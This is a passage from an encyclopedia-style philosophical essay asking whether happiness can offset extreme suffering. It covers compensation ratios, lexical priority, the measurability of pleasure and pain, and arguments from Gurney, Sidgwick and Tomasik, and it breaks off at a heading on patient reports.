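# Can suffering be offset by happiness? Extreme suffering, commensurability and the adding up of welfare

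## What does it mean for happiness to offset suffering?

In ethics, happiness offsets suffering when it makes up for it, so that having both is no worse than having neither. Classical utilitarianism, the theory that the best act is the one that leaves the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, implies that enough happiness can offset any suffering. Some philosophers deny this only for extreme suffering, such as torture or a severe cluster headache, while others deny it for every pain, even a pinprick. The question matters for judging whether a life or a whole world that contains both great happiness and great suffering is good on balance. Writers also use "outweighs", "compensates for" and "counterbalances" to mean "offsets".

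Suppose a patient has an illness that will soon kill her painlessly. An operation would cause her two weeks of severe pain and give her ten good years. To say that the years offset the pain is to say that having both is no worse for her than having neither, and hardly anyone would deny that. The illness in this example is painless because most real surgery causes pain now to prevent worse pain later, and even a person who sees no value in happiness can approve of that, since it reduces total suffering.

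Now suppose that someone could create a group of people. One of them would live through a century of torture, and the rest, of whom there could be any number, would live long and happy lives. To say that happiness offsets suffering here is to say that for some number of happy lives, however large, creating the whole group is no worse than creating nobody. The tortured person and the happy people do not benefit each other. Many people who approve of the operation will recoil from this. But this case differs from the operation in two ways, since the suffering is far worse than the patient's and the benefit goes to other people. We can't tell from the reaction alone which difference causes it.

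### Four questions that run together

People can compare pleasure and pain roughly without units, as when they judge that a good dinner is not worth a broken leg. Utilitarian sums require much more. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick thought that ordinary prudence tacitly takes all pleasures and pains to bear "a finite ratio to each other", which makes them commensurable, or measurable on one common scale. The philosopher Simon Knutsson does not believe that happiness and suffering come in quantities with enough structure to be added up. Doubts like his do not rule out comparison, since someone who thinks a day of torture is worse than any number of mild headaches has compared the two without giving a ratio.

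Even if happiness and suffering can be measured on one scale, a unit of suffering might count for more than a unit of happiness. The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist began their 1995 study of the subject from a firm intuition that it does. The compensation ratio expresses this difference as the amount of happiness needed to offset a given amount of suffering.

Whether any amount of happiness can offset suffering is a separate question from how much it would take. Someone who thinks that suffering counts a thousand times as much as happiness can still think that enough happiness always offsets it, while someone who values happiness highly can think that no amount of it would offset some suffering. In his *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”*, Magnus Vinding makes the point that more happiness may be good and yet unable to outweigh intense suffering.

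Finally, an outcome can be good on balance and still be wrong to bring about. The ten good years offset the patient's pain, but a surgeon may not operate on her against her will. Philosophers call a ranking of outcomes from better to worse an axiology, and it takes further theory to get from that ranking to what people may do. Thought experiments about offsetting often mix the two. In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, the happiness of all the citizens depends on the misery of one child in a cellar, and a few citizens walk away rather than accept this. Many readers side with them, and the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld used an earlier case of this type, from William James, to support the idea that some suffering cannot be compensated. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) argues that readers are instead judging that the citizens wrong the child, which they can do without ranking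 the outcome as worse. Mogensen then moves the child to a far-off country and makes the city's happiness independent of her, except that rescuing her would destroy it. His own reaction disappears. Mayerfeld reports that his remains when the child's suffering is no longer a means to anyone's benefit. Two philosophers' reactions are weak evidence either way, but any fair test of offsetting has to remove the wrongdoing, as Mogensen does.

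### Adding up within a life and between lives

Aggregation means combining the welfare of different people, or of different moments, into one overall judgement. The simplest way to do this is total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* (Thornley 2022) describes the method: assign each person a number that is positive for a good life, negative for a bad one and zero for a life that is neither, then add the numbers. If the tortured life scores −10,000 and each happy life scores 50, then 200 happy lives bring the total to zero, and one more makes the whole group better than nobody existing. A worse torture would require more happy lives, but as long as its score is finite, some number of them is enough.

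Most arguments also rely on transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. This seemingly harmless principle lets us compare two very different outcomes through a chain of intermediate ones, each close to its neighbours, and so reach conclusions that nobody would have accepted in a single step. Some philosophers reject transitivity for this reason. Mogensen cannot take that option seriously, and most others writing on the subject agree with him.

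Adding up welfare across moments in one life raises different worries from adding it up across people. The patient who suffers on the operating table is the same person who enjoys the ten years. In the torture case, the victim receives no compensation because the happiness belongs to others, and Karl Popper objected especially to setting one person's pain against another's pleasure. Vinding (2020) reports in *On purported positive goods “outweighing” suffering* that the psychologist Richard Ryder and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accept offsetting within a life but reject it between lives. Arthur Schopenhauer rejected both, writing that his present well-being could not undo his earlier sufferings.

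The distinction also affects how to read the formal versions of these views. Mogensen defines lexical threshold negative utilitarianism as the claim that there is some terrible level of lifetime welfare such that adding even one life at that level makes any population worse, however many good lives are added with it. He derives it from premises that many people find plausible, though he does not endorse it. Because the definition concerns the welfare of whole lives, it allows that a year of torture followed by centuries of joy could be a good life. Someone could therefore hold this view about populations and still think it reasonable to accept terrible suffering for the sake of their own later happiness.

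### One harm at three rates

A numerical example helps distinguish a steep compensation ratio from a refusal to offset. Suppose an ordinary happy day contains one unit of happiness and a certain bout of agony contains 100 units of suffering.

At a ratio of 1 to 1, a hundred happy days offset the agony. At 1,000,000 to 1, it takes 100 million happy days, or about 274,000 years, whether one person has them all or 100 million people have one each. The third possibility is that the agony has lexical priority over happiness, which means that no amount of happiness outweighs any amount of agony. "Lexical" refers to dictionary order, in which "azure" comes before "baby" because of its first letter, whatever letters follow.

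| Happiness that comes with the agony | 1 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 | Lexical priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 happy days | offsets it | does not | does not |
| 10 million happy days | offsets it | does not | does not |
| 8 billion happy days, about one for everyone alive | offsets it | offsets it | does not |

In general, if harm counts *k* times as much as happiness, a harm of *s* together with happiness of *h* is worth *h* − *ks*, which is no worse than nothing once *h* reaches *ks*. For every finite *k* there is such an *h*, so even a view that sets the ratio at a million to one allows happiness to offset suffering. Thornley, in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, calls such views Archimedean, after the property of a scale on which enough copies of a small amount always exceed any larger amount.

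The difference between the last two columns matters only in very large populations, because no single patient will live another 274,000 years. Happiness still has value under lexical priority. Given a choice between the agony alone and the same agony with 8 billion happy days, someone who accepts lexical priority prefers the second, because the suffering is equal and happiness breaks the tie. Some writers use the word "lexical" more loosely. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Clarifying lexical thresholds* defines one bad as lexically worse than another if *some* amount of it, such as a full day of the most extreme suffering, is worse than any amount of the other. This definition leaves open whether one second of that suffering would also be worse than any amount of the other bad.

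The table uses units of happiness and suffering, but these are hard to define. Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), notes that the two have no obvious natural unit in common. If a unit measures moral importance, then a unit of each counts equally by definition, and giving suffering extra weight is meaningless. He thinks the only workable choice is to measure how much each adds to or takes from the person's own well-being. But suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 of happiness, and is better off for it. If happiness has only a tenth of the moral weight of suffering, the 10 units of happiness count as 1, and the trade's total value is 1 − 5 = −4. The trade is then good for every person but bad overall. This is a serious objection to a ratio that morality imposes on top of what is good for people. It does not apply to a ratio that already describes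 how much happiness the sufferer would need for the trade to be good for her. Knutsson (2016) replies to Ord that ordinary utilitarians must also explain what they mean by giving happiness and suffering equal weight.

### Who holds what

On one view, enough happiness can offset any suffering, so some number of happy lives would outweigh the suffering in the torture case. Total utilitarianism implies this view, and Thornley lists Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer among the theory's defenders. Ord also argues for the view. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends aggregation in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (2026), whose title states a related claim about harms alone. Philosophers who give suffering extra weight at some finite exchange rate also accept that enough happiness can offset any suffering, although Ord counts them as "weak" negative utilitarians.

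Ord's appeal to ordinary life gives some support to offsetting. People go to the gym, or sprint for a bus so as not to miss the theatre, and seem better off for it. Knutsson doubts that such cases involve suffering, since a healthy person who is out of breath may never fall below neutral. He also points out that exercise prevents later misery. He is probably right about the gym. The patient's two weeks of severe pain are a better example, because the patient does suffer and the operation prevents no other suffering.

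Holders of the threshold view accept the operation but reject the torture, because they think happiness can offset suffering only up to some level of badness. Ord understands David Pearce, who advocates using biotechnology to abolish suffering, to hold a version of this view. Knutsson attributes a similar view to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who could not see how any amount of good might counterbalance certain evils. Knutsson also shows that the view need not treat any suffering as infinitely bad, though critics tend to read it that way. If the total value of happiness can never exceed 1 million units, however much happiness there is, then happiness can offset suffering worth −500,000 units but not suffering worth −2 million, and all these numbers are finite. However, such a cap also limits how many lesser harms happiness can offset. Happiness could offset either of two harms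 of 600,000 units alone but not both together, and it could not offset a large enough number of small pains. This version will therefore not satisfy someone who adopted the threshold view because torture seems special.

A few thinkers hold that happiness cannot offset any suffering. Schopenhauer thought that the mere existence of evil settles the question, since nothing good can wipe it away. Clark Wolf gives happiness positive value of its own but denies that pleasures and pains cancel out. Harnad's view is unclear. Vinding summarizes him as rejecting offsetting only between people, but Knutsson quotes him as writing that "only pain matters morally", which would mean that nothing could offset pain even within one life.

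Ord objects to two versions of the view that happiness cannot offset suffering. If only suffering counts, it makes no difference whether a utopia without pain stays as it is or declines to a life of muzak and potatoes. If happiness counts but any suffering takes priority, it would be right to reduce the utopia to muzak and potatoes to spare one inhabitant the prick of a rose thorn, even though she finds the smell of the rose well worth it. Vinding suggests a fairer test, in which nobody exists yet and we choose whether to create a paradise that would impose suffering on one being. Refusing to create it seems less monstrous than wrecking a paradise that already exists. But the prick is still a very minor harm, and the woman herself would accept it, so the new test weakens Ord's objection without answering it.

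Finally, there may be no precise amount of happiness that offsets a given amount of suffering. Thornley's example is a child who must finish a hundred peas to get a helping of jelly. The trade may be neither worth making nor worth refusing. If the peas and the jelly balanced exactly, removing one pea would make the trade worth making, but it need not. He concludes that exchange rates between goods and bads are imprecise. On this view, completeness, the principle that of any two outcomes one is at least as good as the other, is false. Wlodek Rabinowicz has developed a related idea about lives.

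Thornley's formal version replaces the single ratio with a range of admissible weights, and one outcome is at least as good as another only if it is so on every weighting. In his illustration, the weight on happiness ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and suffering gets the remainder. Suppose a package contains 6 units of suffering. With 9 or more units of happiness, it is at least as good as nothing on every weighting (0.4 × 9 = 0.6 × 6). With 4 or fewer, it is not better than nothing on any weighting. Between 4 and 9, the weightings disagree, so the package is neither worse than nothing nor at least as good, and "no worse than neither" is no longer a clear test of whether the happiness has offset the suffering. This kind of vagueness is still compatible with offsetting, since 9 units are enough. It would rule out offsetting only if the admissible weights on happiness came arbitrarily close to zero,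 because then no finite amount of happiness would be enough on every weighting.

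## Can pleasure and pain be measured on one scale?

Any sum in which happiness cancels suffering needs numbers for both. Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* lists the commensurability of pleasures and pains as the first assumption of hedonism, because nobody can aim at the greatest total of things that cannot be added. He reasoned that if one pain is more intense than another in some definite ratio, the milder pain must equal the sharper one in amount if it lasts long enough at the same intensity. A toothache three times as intense as a headache contains as much pain in one hour as the headache does in three.

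A hedonist who balances pains against pleasures also needs a point where one turns into the other. Sidgwick called this point the "hedonistic zero", a perfectly neutral feeling, and he treated pain as a negative quantity of pleasure. He thought we come close to neutrality quite often, since otherwise every change from pleasure to pain would have to be abrupt. But he denied that it is our normal condition, because in his experience a healthy person free of pain and drudgery gets frequent moderate pleasure from ordinary living. He also rejected Epicurus's doctrine that freedom from pain is the highest pleasure. If that doctrine were true, nothing would be better than painlessness, so there would be nothing to offset a pain.

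Sidgwick admitted that he did not know that pleasures and pains have definite amounts. We rarely feel two experiences side by side, so we compare them in imagination. According to the *Methods of Ethics*, the most we can conclude is that if we could feel them together, exactly as we felt them apart, we would find one more desirable than the other in some definite ratio. Experience cannot verify this, although Sidgwick thought that it does not contradict it either. He added that we are always more responsive to some pleasures and pains than to others. His remedy was to repeat the estimate in different moods and take the average, which he expected to yield only a rough approximation. Averaging helps to correct for passing moods, but not for an error that is present in every calm moment, such as a failure to imagine how bad severe pain is.

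Sidgwick did not think that hedonism strictly requires finite ratios between pleasures. If some pleasures had lexical priority over others, the hedonist could ignore the lesser kind whenever the greater was at stake. Sidgwick doubted that human pleasures are like this, and he disagreed in a footnote with Edmund Gurney's claim that torture has this kind of priority over moderate pain. Later writers often conflate two assumptions that he separated: that all pleasures and pains can be ranked in one order, and that any two of them stand in a finite ratio.

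### What a burn, grief and boredom have in common

The heterogeneity objection is that pains seem to share no common feel that a single scale could measure. Things can differ in how much of a property they have only if they share that property. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Moen lists burns, hangovers, nightmares, guilt, boredom and the smell of sour milk among the things philosophers call pains in the broad sense. The philosopher Rem Edwards denied that intense grief is even the same kind of disagreeable feeling as a burn or a bee sting. Bodily pains also differ from each other, since some throb and others stab or shoot. So it is unclear what it would mean to call grief twice as painful as a burn.

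However, people easily rank such experiences. A jammed finger hurts more than a pinprick and less than surgery without anaesthetic. Patients do not seem confused when they have to rate their pain from zero to five on a standard questionnaire. Moen points out that a single activity can go from pleasant to neutral to painful. For example, the first four slices of bread are pleasant, the next two are neutral, and from the seventh on, eating becomes painful. He concludes that a good theory must allow for both the variety of these experiences and the fact that people can rank them.

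One way to do this is to look for the common element in our responses to experiences. Sidgwick himself did this. He could find no quality common to all pleasures except that we apprehend them, while we have them, as "desirable". Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, appeals to actual desire instead. He starts from the idea that a sensation is a pleasure if the person who has it wants to be having it, and then adds two conditions. First, the person must want the sensation for its own sake. Someone who cleans a wound with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting, as a sign that the alcohol is working, but the sting is not pleasant. Second, the desire must be for this very sensation, at the time when it occurs. An adult may long for the taste of a sugary cereal that he loved as a child, get exactly that taste, and find it far too sweet. On this theory, pain is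 defined in the same way, with aversion, which is just a desire not to have something, in place of desire.

If feelings are pleasures because we desire them and pains because we are averse to them, then grief and burns can both be pains however different they feel. The theory also explains why pleasure and pain are opposites, which is puzzling if they are simply two feelings, since a note on a piano is not the opposite of a note on a banjo. It also puts them on one scale, where a pleasure is as good as a pain is bad when we desire the one as strongly as we are averse to the other.

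Moen considers theories like this almost certainly false. His main objection is that they get the explanation backwards. We want pancakes because they are pleasant, but if being pleasant consists in being wanted, then we want pancakes because we want them. He also thinks that people can feel pleasure or pain without having the matching desire. They sometimes have a mild pain without wishing it to end, and a pleasant surprise may leave no time to form a desire. Finally, such theories would make hedonism identical to the view that what is good for us is getting what we want.

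Heathwood can answer the objection about surprise, since on his account the desire can arise once the sensation has begun, and he regards the link between hedonism and desire theories as a discovery. The pancake objection is harder to answer, and it also bears on measurement. If we want things because they are pleasant, pleasantness has degrees of its own, which may not match the strength of our desires. Sidgwick's example of tickling gives a reason to expect mismatches, since people struggle hard to stop it though it is hardly painful. Heathwood could reply that by "desire" he means favouring something, which need not show in a struggle. But then the strength of a desire is about as hard to observe as the strength of a pleasure. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (2025) goes further than the pancake objection and uses pleasure and displeasure to explain the difference between positive and negative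 attitudes. Someone who accepts that account cannot define pleasure by a positive attitude without circularity.

Klocksiem (2010), in *Pleasure, Desire and Oppositeness*, argues that desire and aversion are not opposites in the way that pleasure and pain are. To be averse to having a cold is to want not to have one. A cold pains him, but when he is well he takes no pleasure in being well, although his aversion is satisfied. Heathwood's definition of sensory pleasure avoids this problem, because a healthy person has no sensation of not having a cold. A theory that also covers being pleased about facts cannot avoid it so easily. It risks counting every absence of pain as a pleasure, which would shift the zero point of the scale.

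### Pleasure as a kind of volume

Moen prefers the view that pleasure and pain are part of the experience itself. Jeremy Bentham also placed them there, but as a separate quantity attached to each experience, like a reading on an inner gauge. Moen thinks this misdescribes how experiences feel. Someone who jams a finger feels a pain in the finger, not a neutral sensation plus a drop on the gauge. And someone who eats chocolate while pinching a finger can feel pleasure and pain at once, which a single reading could not show.

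On Moen's own theory, dimensionalism, pleasure and pain are opposite directions along a dimension on which experiences vary. He borrows an analogy from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A symphony, falling rain and a bird's chirp sound very different, yet each has a volume, and volume is not an additional sound. Similarly, a burn and a bout of grief differ in almost every way but can both lie on the painful side of one dimension. Because the pain is in the experience, we can dislike the experience for being painful, so the pancake problem does not arise.

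Moen then infers that pleasures and pains are commensurable because they all have positions on one dimension, so we can compare any two. This convincingly shows that we can rank them, but a ranking does not provide ratios. The analogy with volume also fails on the point that matters for offsetting, because volume runs in one direction from silence, whereas the hedonic dimension, as Moen notes, runs both ways from zero. Even if we could measure units on each side, we would need a reason to think that one unit of pain equals one unit of pleasure. Dimensionalism is therefore compatible with Petrarch's claim that a thousand pleasures are not worth one pain.

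### From an order to a ratio

Scales differ in how much information their numbers give. Finishing places in a race give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. Degrees Celsius have equal intervals, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. Length has equal intervals and a natural zero, so one length can be twice another. Total utilitarianism requires pleasure and pain to be measurable on this last type of scale, in the same unit.

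Klocksiem (2009), in *On the Measurability of Pleasure and Pain*, argues that pleasure and pain can be measured, at least in principle. Some of the objections he answers are weak. One is that pleasures vanish as soon as they occur, so we can't keep a standard pleasure as the French once kept a standard metre. But we can't keep a standard second either, and we measure time very well. He is less successful with a puzzle about toothache. Critics grant that five aching teeth are worse than two, but see no sense in asking whether curing *one* tooth brings more relief to the man with five or to the man with two. Klocksiem imagines a dentist who leaves each man with one aching tooth, and observes that the man who began with five has had the greater relief. That is true, but it answers an easier question. The fall from five to one includes the fall from two to one, so we only need to rank the pains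 to see which relief is greater. A ranking isn't enough to settle whether the fall from five to four is a greater relief than the fall from two to one, which is what the critics asked.

He also argues that the intervals between intensities are real because intensities, unlike places in a race, form a continuum. But continuity doesn't establish real intervals. Suppose we number three pains 1, 2 and 3. Squaring every number on the scale makes them 1, 4 and 9, which preserves the order and the continuity but turns two equal gaps into gaps of 3 and 5. We need something besides order and continuity to determine which numbering is right.

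Duration might give us a ratio scale for intensity, because time has such a scale and people can trade intensity against time. Hastings Rashdall, whom Klocksiem follows here, argued that if someone is indifferent between one minute of one pleasure and two minutes of another, the first is twice as intense. James Griffin applied a similar method to things people value. In his example, a man would give up 5 hours of leisure to save a chestnut tree, 10 to save a stone wall and 20 to save a copse, so the copse is worth twice the wall, and more than the wall and the tree together. One objection is that a six-hour baseball game is not twice as enjoyable as a three-hour one. Klocksiem replies that boredom lowers the intensity, and that the method requires holding intensity fixed.

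He admits that this is hard to carry out. He enjoyed the last out of a historic baseball game far more than a fine catch in the fourth inning, but he is not sure how much longer the milder pleasure would have to last to equal the greater one, and he has no reliable procedure for assigning the numbers. He compares this to friction in a balance, which blurs our readings of mass without making mass itself imprecise. The comparison is a fair defence, because not knowing an amount does not prove that there is none. But it gives his view little positive support, because many independent instruments give matching readings of mass, while for pleasure we have only the judgement in question.

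Skyrms and Narens (2018), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, show that if a person's comparisons between episodes were orderly enough, they would place that person's pleasure and pain on a single ratio scale. Suppose that an hour spent two-thirds at intensity A and one-third at intensity B is exactly as good as an hour at intensity C. Then C lies a third of the way from A to B, and many such comparisons fix all the intervals. Duration also fixes a natural zero, which divides pleasure from pain. An episode of no duration has no value, so zero is the intensity at which adding more time makes an episode neither better nor worse.

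However, the unit is still arbitrary, so one person's numbers cannot be added to another's. In an example from Skyrms and Narens, Peter gets 5 from one option and 4 from another, while Paul gets 2 and 3, so both options total 7. Multiplying Peter's numbers by 100 changes nothing real, but it puts the first option ahead by 502 to 403. Multiplying the two people's numbers together avoids this problem, since the second option is ahead by 12 to 10 and stays ahead after the change. But Skyrms and Narens find no sensible rule, whether by adding or multiplying, for a group in which some people are in net pleasure and others in net pain, such as a tortured person and a happy crowd. Anyone who claims that the crowd's happiness offsets the torture must find a common unit for different people elsewhere. The patient who trades two weeks of pain for ten good years does not have this problem, because the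 pain and the good years are both hers.

### Can two pains be equally intense?

A more radical objection is that intensity can't be measured in numbers at all, even for one person. Persson (2014), in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of “Better/Worse than”*, starts from the fact that pain depends on a physical stimulus but is distinct from it. Suppose a man feels no difference between two stimuli unless their strengths differ by at least two units. If stimuli X, Y and Z have strengths of one, two and three units, X feels exactly as painful to him as Y, and Y exactly as painful as Z, but Z feels worse than X. Sameness of felt intensity is therefore not transitive, while equality of numbers is. Any number assigned to Y would have to equal the numbers for both X and Z, which must be different because Z feels worse.

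This argument does not apply to duration. If rods X and Z differ in length and each seems to match rod Y, then at least one of the matches was slightly off. How long a sensation lasts likewise does not depend on anyone noticing. Derek Parfit thought the same of how bad a pain is, and held that a pain could become slightly less bad without the sufferer noticing. Persson replies that pain exists only as something felt, so it has no unfelt differences. If the man reports no difference and never chooses one pinprick over the other, nothing remains that could make one more painful.

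Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Persson*, would have welcomed the argument, since he doubts that "better than" is always transitive, but he could not make sense of it. If the badness of Y depends only on Y, then it has one value, which cannot equal two different values. He suspects that the three pains have close but distinct values and that we fail to tell neighbouring ones apart. Persson had anticipated the first point. He holds that Y's painfulness belongs both to the kind that one or two units cause and to the kind that two or three units cause, so it matches X in one respect and Z in the other. I find it hard to see how these kinds could differ in felt painfulness when a single pain is a perfect instance of both. Temkin's explanation is simpler and lets us keep the numbers, since the pains can have the values 1, 2 and 3 if the man notices only gaps of two or more.

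If Persson is right even so, the problem isn't limited to torture. Suppose pain Y is minimally less intense than X but lasts much longer, and Z is minimally less intense than Y and lasts much longer again. Then Y may be worse than X, and Z worse than Y, and yet X worse than Z, because the difference in intensity is noticeable only between X and Z. We could no longer infer from the first two comparisons that Z is worse than X, and we couldn't add up even ordinary pains and pleasures. Persson's argument therefore doesn't particularly support the view that happiness can offset headaches but not torture.

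### How far the scale reaches

Even if duration gives good ratios for headaches, toothaches and dull afternoons, Klocksiem's argument from trade-offs requires more. Its premise is that for *any* episode of pain there is a milder and longer one that contains just as much. Someone who believes that no length of mild headache is as bad as an hour of torture will reject this premise, and success with toothaches gives them no reason to reconsider, because it doesn't test the premise for extreme pain. The premise is a form of the Archimedean property, which Skyrms and Narens also assume. They grant that this property, continuity and the completeness of the ordering are all psychologically questionable.

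If agony has lexical priority over headache, every painful episode still has a definite place in a transitive ranking. Two hours of agony can count as twice as bad as one, and the same goes for headache. But no finite ratio relates an hour of headache to an hour of agony. Real numbers cannot represent such a ranking, although some other number systems can.

Questionnaires don't help much in deciding whether our own pains are like this. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023) points out that the usual scales from 0 to 10 imply that the most intense experience is at most ten times as intense as the mildest. A patient with a cluster headache can only circle 10, whether the pain is ten times as intense as the mildest, ten thousand times as intense, or more intense than any finite multiple of it.

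## Does extreme suffering differ in kind from ordinary pain?

Edmund Gurney, a Victorian essayist, believed that some pains are worse than any finite amount of mild pain. He gave up studying medicine after four years because he could not bear the suffering he saw in a teaching hospital, and he lived with chronic neuralgia, a nerve pain, in his face. His essay "A Chapter in the Ethics of Pain" appeared in the *Fortnightly Review* in 1881 and in his collection *Tertium Quid* in 1887. Greatrex, in the biographical essay *Edmund Gurney*, summarises its view as being that no amount of moderate suffering, spread over any number of individuals, can equal intolerable pain in one. Sidgwick reported the doctrine as the claim that experience shows torture can be "incommensurable with moderate pain".

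Gurney wanted to settle when scientists may hurt animals. Parliament had begun licensing experiments on live animals in 1876, but the public quarrel about them continued. He accepted experiments that caused slight, brief distress if they promised great benefits to people and animals, but rejected those that caused severe pain and those that scientists did out of mere curiosity or ambition. In a letter to T. L. Brunton of 14 February 1882, Darwin agreed with almost everything Gurney wrote, but called it a "gigantic mistake" to forbid experiments unless someone can predict an immediate good.

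The difference in kind supports only part of Gurney's rule. It rules out putting a dog through agony to cure any number of people of a mild complaint. But if the disease is agonising too, the pain on both sides is of the same kind, and one dog's agony might prevent the agony of thousands. Gurney thought numbers mattered. The Spectator's 1888 review of *Tertium Quid* quotes his argument that anyone who values one stranger's happiness ought to value the equal happiness of two strangers more, just as two pounds weigh more than one. So a complete ban on inflicting severe pain needs a further premise, for example that scientists may not use an animal in this way whatever the result.

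He also weighed suffering against the value of life as a whole. He wrote that if there were no hope of a life after death to relieve the worst and most lasting suffering, to be consistent he would have to want the human race to end at once. This does not follow from his view of torture and moderate pain. Even if torture is worse than any amount of moderate pain, some great happiness could still offset it, if there is also a kind of happiness that exceeds any amount of mild contentment. Sidgwick knew of people who claimed that a moment of rapture was worth more than an eternity of lesser pleasure, though he suspected them of deliberately exaggerating.

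Sidgwick took Gurney more seriously but disagreed for two reasons. The doctrine did not match his own experience, and it did not match common sense, because people known for their caution do not think it reasonable to undergo the greatest conceivable amount of moderate pain to avoid the smallest extra risk of agony. The first reason is weak, since Sidgwick does not say which pains he had in mind, and Gurney could also appeal to experience. The second has more force, because if agony were beyond all comparison with moderate pain, we would expect prudent people to go to extraordinary lengths to avoid it. But they may neglect a tiny risk only because it is tiny, just as they run small risks of death for trivial conveniences without thinking death trivial.

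### Marks that might set agony apart

Extreme suffering could differ in kind from ordinary pain as an experience, if it involves something that ordinary pain lacks, or only in value, if no amount of ordinary pain is as bad. *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* (Tomasik 2015) defends a difference in value without claiming a difference in experience. Tomasik presumes that what happens in the brain under extreme torture is not infinitely greater than what happens in moderate suffering, but he feels strongly that no happiness compensates for an experience such as burning to death over twenty minutes. This feeling alone gives people who do not share it no reason to prioritise extreme suffering, and it leaves open which pains should have priority. A recognisable feature that sets the experience of extreme suffering apart would help with both problems, and writers have suggested several.

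The most familiar argument for a difference in kind is that extreme suffering is unbearable. Taken literally, the word fits few pains, since most people who call a pain unbearable have lived through it. Patients with cluster headache, a disorder that causes attacks of stabbing pain behind one eye, may live through several attacks a day for weeks. So "unbearable" must mean something else, such as that nobody could willingly go on with the pain.

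A line drawn elsewhere on the scale does not set extreme suffering apart from ordinary pain. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexicality*, Klocksiem gives "genuine pain" lexical priority over "discomfort". A broken bone is genuine pain, so it falls on the same side of his line as torture. Someone who accepts his line can still think that enough broken bones are worse than one case of torture.

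The same essay argues that a new kind can begin without a jump in intensity. A slightly unpleasant state is only a little worse than a neutral one, yet no number of neutral states is as bad. This is true, but neutral states contain no badness to add up, whereas mild pains do. The example shows that a tiny step can separate two kinds, but not that this happens anywhere between mild and severe pain, which is what critics of sharp lines deny.

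Another proposed difference is that extreme pain **fills consciousness**. *Quantifying the global burden of extreme pain from cluster headaches* quotes Yves, a French patient, who compares an attack to being plunged into a swimming pool of pain, with nothing left of him but an "agitated lucidity" and the pain. Hayman observed in 1888 that nobody can tempt a man with acute gout or neuralgia to seek sensual enjoyment. This difference explains why many mild pains might not add up to an extreme one. If a million people have mild headaches, each of them can still think about other things, so pain fills no one's consciousness.

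However, great pleasure can crowd out other thoughts too. Tomasik cites lists by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky in which both pleasure and pain make it hard to think about anything else. If agony differs in kind from ordinary pain because it fills consciousness, ecstasy seems to differ in kind from ordinary pleasure for the same reason, and this gives no reason why one should not offset the other. Agony leaves no room for pleasure at the time, but later pleasure might still compensate for it. A patient who accepts an operation for the sake of ten good years expects to enjoy them afterwards.

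A third suggestion is that the sufferer **would give up anything** to end the pain. Yves describes wanting to give everything, including his life, to make it stop. Tomasik thinks a person in agony may prefer relief now to all future pleasure. He speculates that some prisoners have given in under torture even though they believed they would lose eternity in heaven for it. He also quotes the interrogator in Orwell's *1984*, who claims that everyone has something they cannot endure.

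Such a choice is hard to interpret. A person in agony may judge that relief is worth more than future happiness, or may be unable to think about the future at all. Tomasik concedes that addiction and "the heat of the moment" make choices an unreliable guide to how good or bad experiences are. He also describes someone who feels a pleasure so intense that they would accept an eternity of suffering to prolong it. If the choice made in agony proves that no happiness can offset agony, then the choice made in bliss proves that no agony can outweigh bliss, and these conclusions cannot both be true.

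Suicidal thoughts can last beyond the attack, so they might seem to be better evidence. The clinical guideline *Non‐Invasive Vagus Nerve Stimulation in Cluster Headache* reports that 55% of patients have been driven to consider suicide. Van Obberghen, Fabre and Lanteri-Minet (2025) caution in *Cluster headache suicidality* that the exact level is unknown and that people only assume it rises with severity. They also analysed separately the studies that recruited patients through specialist services, which is sensible because specialists probably see the worst cases. The guideline also reports that suicidal thoughts and attempts increase with the length of the illness. This suggests that despair grows with total suffering, and possibly with the dread of more. A single attack that crossed into another kind of badness would not explain the increase.

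### Consent while it lasts

Tomasik's own proposal is that happiness cannot compensate for suffering that the sufferer **would not consent to while it lasts**. Suppose someone in pain has two buttons, "Stop" and "Continue", and continuing will bring something they value later. Later happiness can offset the pain if they would press "Continue" at every moment, but not if at some moment they would press "Stop" whatever the reward. This puts the threshold at a natural point, the intensity where the choice changes. It also seems to respect people's own choices, since a woman who gladly accepts the prick of a thorn to smell a rose would press "Continue".

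The test depends on the reward. Someone who gets nothing in return for a pinprick will press "Stop", even though nobody thinks that a pinprick is beyond compensation. Tomasik therefore suggests imagining that the sufferer will later live through all the pleasures and pains in the world. He admits that this is not quite coherent, because one brain could not have every creature's experiences, and that some people might still refuse the pinprick because they do not care about the pleasures of paradise.

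People also differ in what they can consent to. A prisoner who keeps a secret under torture for the sake of his friends goes on pressing "Continue" through a pain that would make another prisoner press "Stop". Either the same pain is beyond compensation in one man and not in the other, or the two men are not in the same pain. Swenson supports the second answer in *Pain's Evils*. He holds that a pain includes the beliefs, fears, feelings of helplessness and meaning that come with the sensation, so a prisoner who can make sense of his ordeal has a different pain from one who cannot. This account saves the consent test, but it means that intensity alone no longer marks suffering as extreme, and that we cannot tell from the injury whether someone's suffering is extreme.

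Elliot Olds, whom Tomasik cites, found another difficulty. Suppose someone agrees to a period of torture for a great reward, and during the torture a third button would end the pain at once by returning them to the moment before they agreed. Their brain would also return to its earlier state, so they would agree again. Someone who presses this button instead of the one that ends their existence wants relief but has not rejected the bargain. Tomasik expects that he would choose nonexistence, because he would not want the torture to happen again. Others may choose differently, so wanting a pain to stop does not always mean judging that nothing could make up for it.

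If a person in agony can veto a trade of suffering for happiness, the same reasoning lets a person in bliss impose one. Tomasik calls this opposite view valid, if counterintuitive, and says he sides with the sufferer because of his own emotions about what matters. The consent test therefore shows a difference in value only to people who already believe there is one.

### What patients report

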